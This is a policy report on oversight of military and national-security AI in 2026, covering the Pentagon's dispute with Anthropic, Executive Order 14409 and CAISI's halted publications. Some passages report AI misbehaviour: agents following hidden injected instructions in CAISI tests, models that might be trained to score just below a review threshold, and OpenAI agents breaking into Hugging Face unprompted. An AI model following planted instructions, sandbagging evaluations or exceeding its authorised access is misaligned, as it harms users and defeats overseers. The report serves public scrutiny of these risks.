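Under those rules, the company must reduce the risks to patients, check that its training data suits the job, document how the software works and show that it is accurate. It must also tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death after the software ranked a patient too low. The hospital must keep the software's logs and assign trained staff who can overrule the software. A public hospital must also assess how the software could affect patients' rights before using it.

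None of the hospital's duties under the act apply to the army. It does not have to keep logs or train medics to recognize the software's mistakes, and nobody has to report a soldier's death to a civilian regulator. The Geneva Conventions still require the army to treat the wounded in order of medical urgency, but they set no limit on how often triage software may be wrong.

The company's own duties depend on whether it supplies a product "exclusively" for military use. A product sold to both civilians and the army must meet all the civilian requirements, and the army benefits from the testing. Those requirements do not apply to a separate version built only for the army.

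### Moving between civilian and military use

A military system comes under the AI Act if someone later uses it for civilian work, even temporarily. If the French army lent its field hospitals to a city after an earthquake, the hospitals' triage software would need to comply. Ordinary police work is not exempt either, so a police force that took over an army's surveillance software would have to follow the act.

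Anthropic's Claude shows how much the military version of an AI model can differ from the civilian one. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each request but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores. Civilian safeguards can also obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the CDC, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

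Flaws in a civilian AI model can carry over to its military version. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that the two are often poorly separated, which gives attackers new ways into military systems. For example, someone who plants false material in a commercial model's training data might also affect a military system built on that model. Khlaaf and Myers West also expect military standards to spread to civilian uses. Because armies and civilian engineers borrow each other's rules, a low standard for military AI could later become normal in policing or the power grid.

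### Military safety standards

Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers list everything that could go wrong with a system and rate each hazard by how severe and how likely it is. An armed drone, for example, might fire on its own side. That could kill someone, so it belongs in the worst of four severity classes. The risk is "high" if the chance of it happening during the drone's life is at least one in a thousand, and "serious" if the chance is between one in a thousand and one in a million.

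Engineers must first try to remove a hazard by design, perhaps by making a drone unable to fire in certain areas. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people paying attention. If a high risk remains, a senior official must formally accept it. Software with more control gets more scrutiny. If it could kill someone before anyone can step in, engineers must examine its design and code as well as test it.

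The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the military standard is stricter on accuracy. But the official who accepts the risk works for the department that wants the weapon, and an injured civilian cannot sue to enforce the standard.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, sets further requirements for weapons that choose their own targets. These weapons must work under realistic conditions and let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

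The directive does not ban such weapons or specify how much human judgment is appropriate. The standards that bind European armies are just as open to interpretation. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive at any time. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the requirement for human judgment into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

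### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon in combat-like conditions. The services run most of these tests, but the office approves the plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has reported.

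On May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors. He said it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services still test their own weapons, but they also want those weapons, much as the AEC wanted plutonium. The office that checks their testing now has about half as many people.

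The cuts applied to every kind of weapon, but they came as the Pentagon was trying to use more AI, for which it has the fewest established tests.

### The 2024 memorandum and Memorandum 11

President Biden set rules for AI in national security systems in October 2024, in a memorandum with a published framework. The framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the AI in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it, although senior officials could waive these requirements.

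President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, usually called Memorandum 11, is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

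Memorandum 11 still requires that AI systems be reliable and controllable, that agencies test them rigorously, and that commanders remain responsible for how their units use them. It also ordered a new policy within 90 days for AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as is appropriate. If officials took that instruction seriously, the new policy could be about as demanding as Biden's.

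The memorandum leaves most details to later documents, including a classified annex. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, but his list of banned uses was public. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the new memorandum for offering only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

Memorandum 11 also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how he would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no new version appears to have come out since.

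### Whether AI companies have loosened the meaning of safety

Military standards protect people only if the Pentagon applies them to AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have engaged in "safety revisionism" by replacing these standards with something weaker while keeping the same vocabulary.

Their main example is the safety case. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. The system has to meet a target that someone else has already set. Industrial safety systems, for instance, have four levels of reliability. At the lowest level, a system may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and at the highest, no more than one time in 10,000. AI companies use the term "safety case" for claims like a model not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one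 or how likely one is allowed to be.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization notices and responds, whereas in AI it usually means trying to get a model to produce harmful answers. This can reveal problems, but it does not show how often the model will fail at a specific military task.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to treating safety as "alignment", which means making a model follow human intentions. A targeting system can do what its operators intend and still kill the wrong people. They cite Israel's use of AI in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls, even though such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic. Another Israeli system estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting cellphones, which missed people whose phones were off and children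 who didn't have one.

The evidence about the Pentagon is thinner. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to study generative AI, mostly evaluated models' general capabilities. A new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it and published little about its testing methods. The Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". This suggests that the Pentagon was moving faster than some of its own experts wanted, but it doesn't show that any program dropped MIL-STD-882. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether one did, because companies keep secret how they build their models and the military classifies how it uses them.

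### Old tests and the cost of delay

One reply is that the existing tests do not suit the new technology. MIL-STD-882 requires engineers to examine the code of software that could kill without human intervention. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can find a fault by reading them. A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of tasks to test. Applied literally, the standard might rule out every such model for the most dangerous jobs, even one that made fewer mistakes than the people who do those jobs now.

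Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that the Pentagon should approve each use of a model rather than the model in general, just as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. Approving each use works well for a narrow job such as translation, where testers can compare the model's output with that of human linguists. The Pentagon already does something similar with Claude, testing it on realistic tasks and comparing its answers with people's. It is harder to approve an AI agent that plans and carries out a long operation by itself, because testers cannot foresee most of the situations it will face.

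Memorandum 11 partly accepts that new tests are needed. It gives the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary (working through the director of the National Security Agency) 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI. It gives the shrunken testing office no role in this work.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently asked for trucks built to withstand roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not start buying them in large numbers until 2007. The White House argues that AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise, so that fewer civilians die. If that is true, every month of testing delays those benefits. But slow purchasing decisions were the main reason the trucks were late, and shorter safety tests would not have helped much.

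Automated weapons have also killed the people they were meant to protect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for enemy targets and shot them down, killing three airmen. Rapid deployment is most important when a system replaces something clearly worse, while systems that can fire before anyone can correct them have the greatest need for careful testing.

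### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic argued that its model was not reliable enough for one kind of military work, and the Pentagon responded by trying to cut the company off. A California court's order sets out the undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

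Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also objected to mass surveillance, partly because he thought existing law had not anticipated the kinds of surveillance AI made possible. Hegseth met him on February 24, 2026, and called the concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

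Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

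Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, made the formal case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, leaving the military with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, referring to a December 2025 offer under which the Pentagon could call Anthropic in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

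Two days after that memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on August 27. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Lin found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, which violated the First Amendment. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

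The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

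The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin was right that Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but the company trains each new version and could teach it to refuse certain tasks, so what Katsas feared is technically possible. The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, which should catch an obvious refusal but might miss a subtle one. Neither court decided whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons.

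The Washington decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work, which is narrower than Hegseth's original ban. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Some agencies continued to work with Anthropic. News reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, the company's new model, and the government later made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

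On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

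### Can a supplier check its customer?

A supplier has an advantage over most outside overseers because it knows its product. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, had seen how it failed, and raised the problem even though it stood to lose a large customer. Rockwell also knew what was wrong with the Rocky Flats plant, but it had little reason to say so because the government paid its bonuses and most of its legal costs.

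Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The limits existed only in a contract, and the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. When one of its executives asked about an operation, the Pentagon used the question as evidence against the company. Hegseth could also turn to competitors, so even if Anthropic kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still use another company's AI in them.

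OpenAI, which made its own deal with the Pentagon, relies more on technical controls. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI keeps full control over its safety systems, runs its models on the cloud and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. This should let it see more than Anthropic could. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

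Memorandum 11 may make either approach difficult. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or significantly change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to the White House. A military has good reason to prevent suppliers from switching off its equipment during a war, but the rule against blocking or disabling systems could also stop a supplier from withdrawing a model after discovering a dangerous fault, unless the Pentagon agreed.

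The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Nobody elected Amodei, and a different chief executive might impose limits that most Americans would oppose. An "all lawful uses" standard leaves the decision to Congress and the courts, where it belongs, but it gives little protection when no law covers a use or when the only rule is a directive that the Pentagon can change.

### OpenAI's offer to oversight bodies

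If companies are poor overseers, another option is to strengthen the public bodies that already have the job. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 18, 2026) announced a program to do this. The company promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. It also plans to test tools that would help authorized reviewers examine the records behind a decision made with AI, including officials' prompts, the model's responses and the other software it used.

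OpenAI says it does not and should not oversee the government. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and their findings, which only authorized officials could see.

The program addresses a shortage of oversight staff. At Groom Lake, the EPA had inspectors with clearances but too few people to cover every secret site, and AI could help a small staff search millions of records. It would not help if an agency refused to hand over the records or if overseers did not know that a secret program existed. The program's $5 million is also a small budget for this work, and part of it consists of OpenAI's own products.

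OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. It sells AI to the Pentagon, so an inspector might use OpenAI's tools to investigate a mistake made by OpenAI's own model. The company says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would let inspectors check one supplier's AI with another's. Congress could avoid the conflict by paying for the tools itself.

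## Classified AI testing and the end of public reports in the United States

The Pentagon tests AI models for its own use and seldom shares the results with outsiders. A small civilian office in the Commerce Department also tested models and published some of its findings until June 2026, when the White House told it to stop publishing. President Trump also gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, the power to decide which new models qualify for early government review.

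### The civilian testing center

The Biden administration founded the office in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but is not a regulator. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In the fall of 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

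CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, so it relies on agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other leading developers. CAISI later reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the description of these later agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

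CAISI did publish some results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering hacking and biology skills, among other things. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. In one experiment the testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. In another experiment the testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, and the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

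A hospital or bank could use figures like these to decide which model to trust with its email. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by June 2026. That count may include tests whose results only the developers saw.

CAISI had little power even before then. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. CAISI had some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the government or the companies had to act on its findings. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted that model in June, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.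 Publishing was therefore one of the few ways CAISI could influence anyone.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Much of the order is about protecting government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers. Its third section covers testing new AI models.

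That section gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only an advisory role, through the secretary of commerce.

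The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organizations that get it early to strengthen their defenses. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review.

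The order also states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, although some critics say the review has become licensing in practice. A general clause says the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot sue under the order, and neither can a hospital that wanted early access and did not get it.

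The Congressional Research Service identifies several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could also attract spies. The order provides no new money.

### What four people could learn about one model

If a new model were unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, criminals could use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital could use it to find and fix the flaws first.

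The developer would learn the most. It would know what the framework requires of it, and the order lets the agencies share their assessment with it "as appropriate" but does not oblige them to. Hickok (2026) warns in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without security clearances might not find out how their own model scored. The engineers who have to fix the model could then know less about the problem than a few cleared colleagues.

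A rural hospital might benefit from the order without learning much about the model. The order names rural hospitals among the organizations that should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the hospital became a trusted partner, it could search its own systems for flaws before criminals had the model. But it does not know how the government and the developer choose partners, or whether its patient records software supplier is one. If it is not chosen, it first encounters the model when everyone else does. It would also get no official report on whether an agent built on the model is easy to hijack, which CAISI had tested for DeepSeek's models.

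The order does not require any report to Congress. A member could ask for a classified briefing, but could not repeat its contents to voters or use them in an open hearing. The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the framework, the clearinghouse appears to depend on a law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share such information. That law was due to expire on September 30, so Congress had to consider renewing the protection without having seen the program's terms. State legislators have even less access, and Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a statement supporting the lawsuit.

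An independent researcher could still test the model once it was on sale, but she could not find out whether the NSA had designated it, what the government had tested or how it had scored. She therefore could not compare her results with the government's, as she sometimes could before June by reading a CAISI report.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its tests while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could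 help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

Some officials thought the order had told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. The industry does not seem to have asked for the change. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tested, had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 30 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter. Budd supported the order's aims and praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", but he wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was DeepSeek, because CAISI's findings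 had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

This is a good objection to how broad the instruction was. A report on the weaknesses of an American model might help an enemy attack people who use it, but a report on a Chinese model that anyone can download mostly warns potential users, and Chinese developers can find the same weaknesses themselves.

More members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In early November, five months into what officials had called a pause, CAISI was still not publishing its research.

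### A framework for invited companies

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

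Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the finished version with staff from invited companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. Semafor reported that companies outside the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to join a program whose terms they had not read. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

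Some of the contents leaked the same day. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. People can use a closed model only through its developer and cannot download it. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, which involves several offices, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions, which makes the government more likely to test the version the public gets.

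Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw or correct a closed model after release, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have downloaded, so early review matters more for open models. However, most of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so the exclusion mainly spares American developers.

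### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms of GOLD EAGLE and the legal authority for both programs. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. It sued on September 1, arguing that developers released new models every few weeks, so the records would be out of date if the request took the usual time.

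The White House science office first responded within two weeks, releasing 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly all of them. On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then refused to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

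In a letter on October 30, Cairncross's office refused to release any of the 30 records the agencies had found, which total 60 pages. The government supplied an index describing each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reviews. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, is what the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the programs. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

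The index showed that the government was approving trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before it finished the framework. It also showed that the government drew these partners from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office. If the AI developers supplied those lists, a hospital that had never been a customer might not have been considered.

The government gave several legal grounds for withholding the records. For the framework and the messages about partners, it cited the FOIA exemption for classified information and warned of "grave damage to national security". This appears to conflict with the official's remark in August. The official may have been imprecise, or the government may have classified the framework later. Rules from 2009 allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official oversees the decision for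 each document.

The government also relied on a 2015 law that protects information companies share with it about cyberattacks and defenses. A judge would have to decide whether the law covers a seven-page procedure or a list of customers. A third ground, the exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications, looks weaker for a finished document that officials had already gone through with companies.

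The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names, because a list of the hospitals and banks that had a powerful hacking model before its release would show thieves where to steal it. But the government could black out the names and still explain how it chooses partners. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and the framework remains secret.

### Who runs CAISI

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating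 the government's AI policy.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that CAISI had no permanent director. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

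Critics worried that the White House might change or soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders would probably not notice if someone did.

CAISI's director has no term of office protected by law, unlike the director of the Navy's reactor program, and no law defines CAISI's main duties. In June, a House committee considered a bill that would write CAISI into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million. A separate draft would authorize $100 million. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department, partly because Commerce's job of promoting business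 could conflict with safety. The AEC had a similar conflict when it both promoted and licensed nuclear power, but moving CAISI to the Pentagon would put it under an agency that buys AI.

### The case for classified tests

Secrecy has advantages for tests of hacking ability. If the government published its tests, attackers could work out which methods it knew how to detect. Hickok, who opposes the order, accepts this point. Developers could also train a model to do well on known questions, or to score just below the threshold and avoid a review. Even a general result could be dangerous if criminals learned from it that a model already on sale was good at breaking into a certain kind of system.

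The NSA is also well placed to run these tests. It has attacked and defended computer networks for decades and knows about flaws that no public test includes. CAISI could not match that experience on $15 million a year. Companies may also share more with a government that keeps their information private.

The order probably led the government to examine more models before release. After Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, the government had relied on CAISI's agreements, which covered only some companies. The Congressional Research Service expects that early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible misuse sooner. Giving trusted partners a month to fix their systems before criminals can use a new model would improve safety, even if nobody outside the program heard about it.

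These arguments justify classifying the test questions and some results, but they do less to justify hiding the length of the review, the companies' duties or the criteria for choosing partners. The Food and Drug Administration publishes its rules for testing drugs while keeping companies' manufacturing secrets confidential. The government also crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses it to set safety standards.

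### What the tests leave out

Hickok mainly objects that the order puts important judgments about AI inside an intelligence agency used to secrecy. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no part in the process. She also argues that people will not be able to get the tests or their results through public records requests. Congress could still ask GAO for an audit, but an audit takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. People can still file records requests, as Protect Democracy did, but FOIA lets the NSA withhold classified records.

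She also objects that the order deals only with hacking. It does not mention privacy, civil liberties or public safety more generally. A model could be bad at hacking and still give dangerous medical advice or help someone make a virus, and the order's tests would not detect either problem. The officials who stopped CAISI's reports were worried about biological weapons. The framework's vague reference to "national security risks" may let reviewers look beyond hacking, but only the participants can tell whether they do.

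The tests may also miss failures that start with the model rather than with a human attacker. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and two outside groups it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on such failures cannot tell whether the government's review tests for them. If it does not, they cannot point out the gap.

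In this case the public learned more from OpenAI and its evaluators than from the government. That is to OpenAI's credit, but the company decided whom to invite, and no law required it to include METR and Redwood. In September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

### Britain's institute

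Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Like the American order, this change moved attention toward deliberate misuse.

But the British institute kept publishing. In December 2025 it released a report on trends across the models it had tested. The report found, for example, that leading models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. From the beginning, the institute had published selected results but kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests. This approach is close to what Budd asked for in the United States.

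The institute also works closely with Britain's security agencies. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, as interim director. An institute can work with intelligence agencies and still report publicly, since governments can choose which findings to classify.

Britain also spends more on testing. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer gives a ratio of nearly one to six, apparently because it also counts CAISI's loan. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The companies write these documents, though, and may have left out problems that CAISI found.

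The British institute is also vulnerable because it depends on voluntary access to models built in another country. In September 2026 Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, whose director acknowledged that it had no access.

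The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American companies could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the classified tests without publishing them. It points out that the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, nobody outside the government has both the expertise and the access to catch it.

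The proposal would give this job to federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The centers would assess each model, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

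Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal no test questions. It would let a rural hospital see whether it qualified and make it harder for officials to reward political friends. The assessors would add time and expense, but less than a new agency would, because the laboratories already exist.

The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, pays for much of these laboratories' work, so a laboratory that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. Its findings would also stay secret, like the report that the EPA's cleared inspectors wrote about Groom Lake.

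The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a stronger example to follow, because its members have security clearances, publish their recommendations, and do not need contracts from the department they inspect. A similar board for AI could read the NSA's results and publish a short statement on whether the tests were sound, without disclosing any of the questions. Creating the board would require an act of Congress, and it would need enough staff to keep up with companies that release new models every few weeks.

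## Security powers as a source of stricter control over AI models

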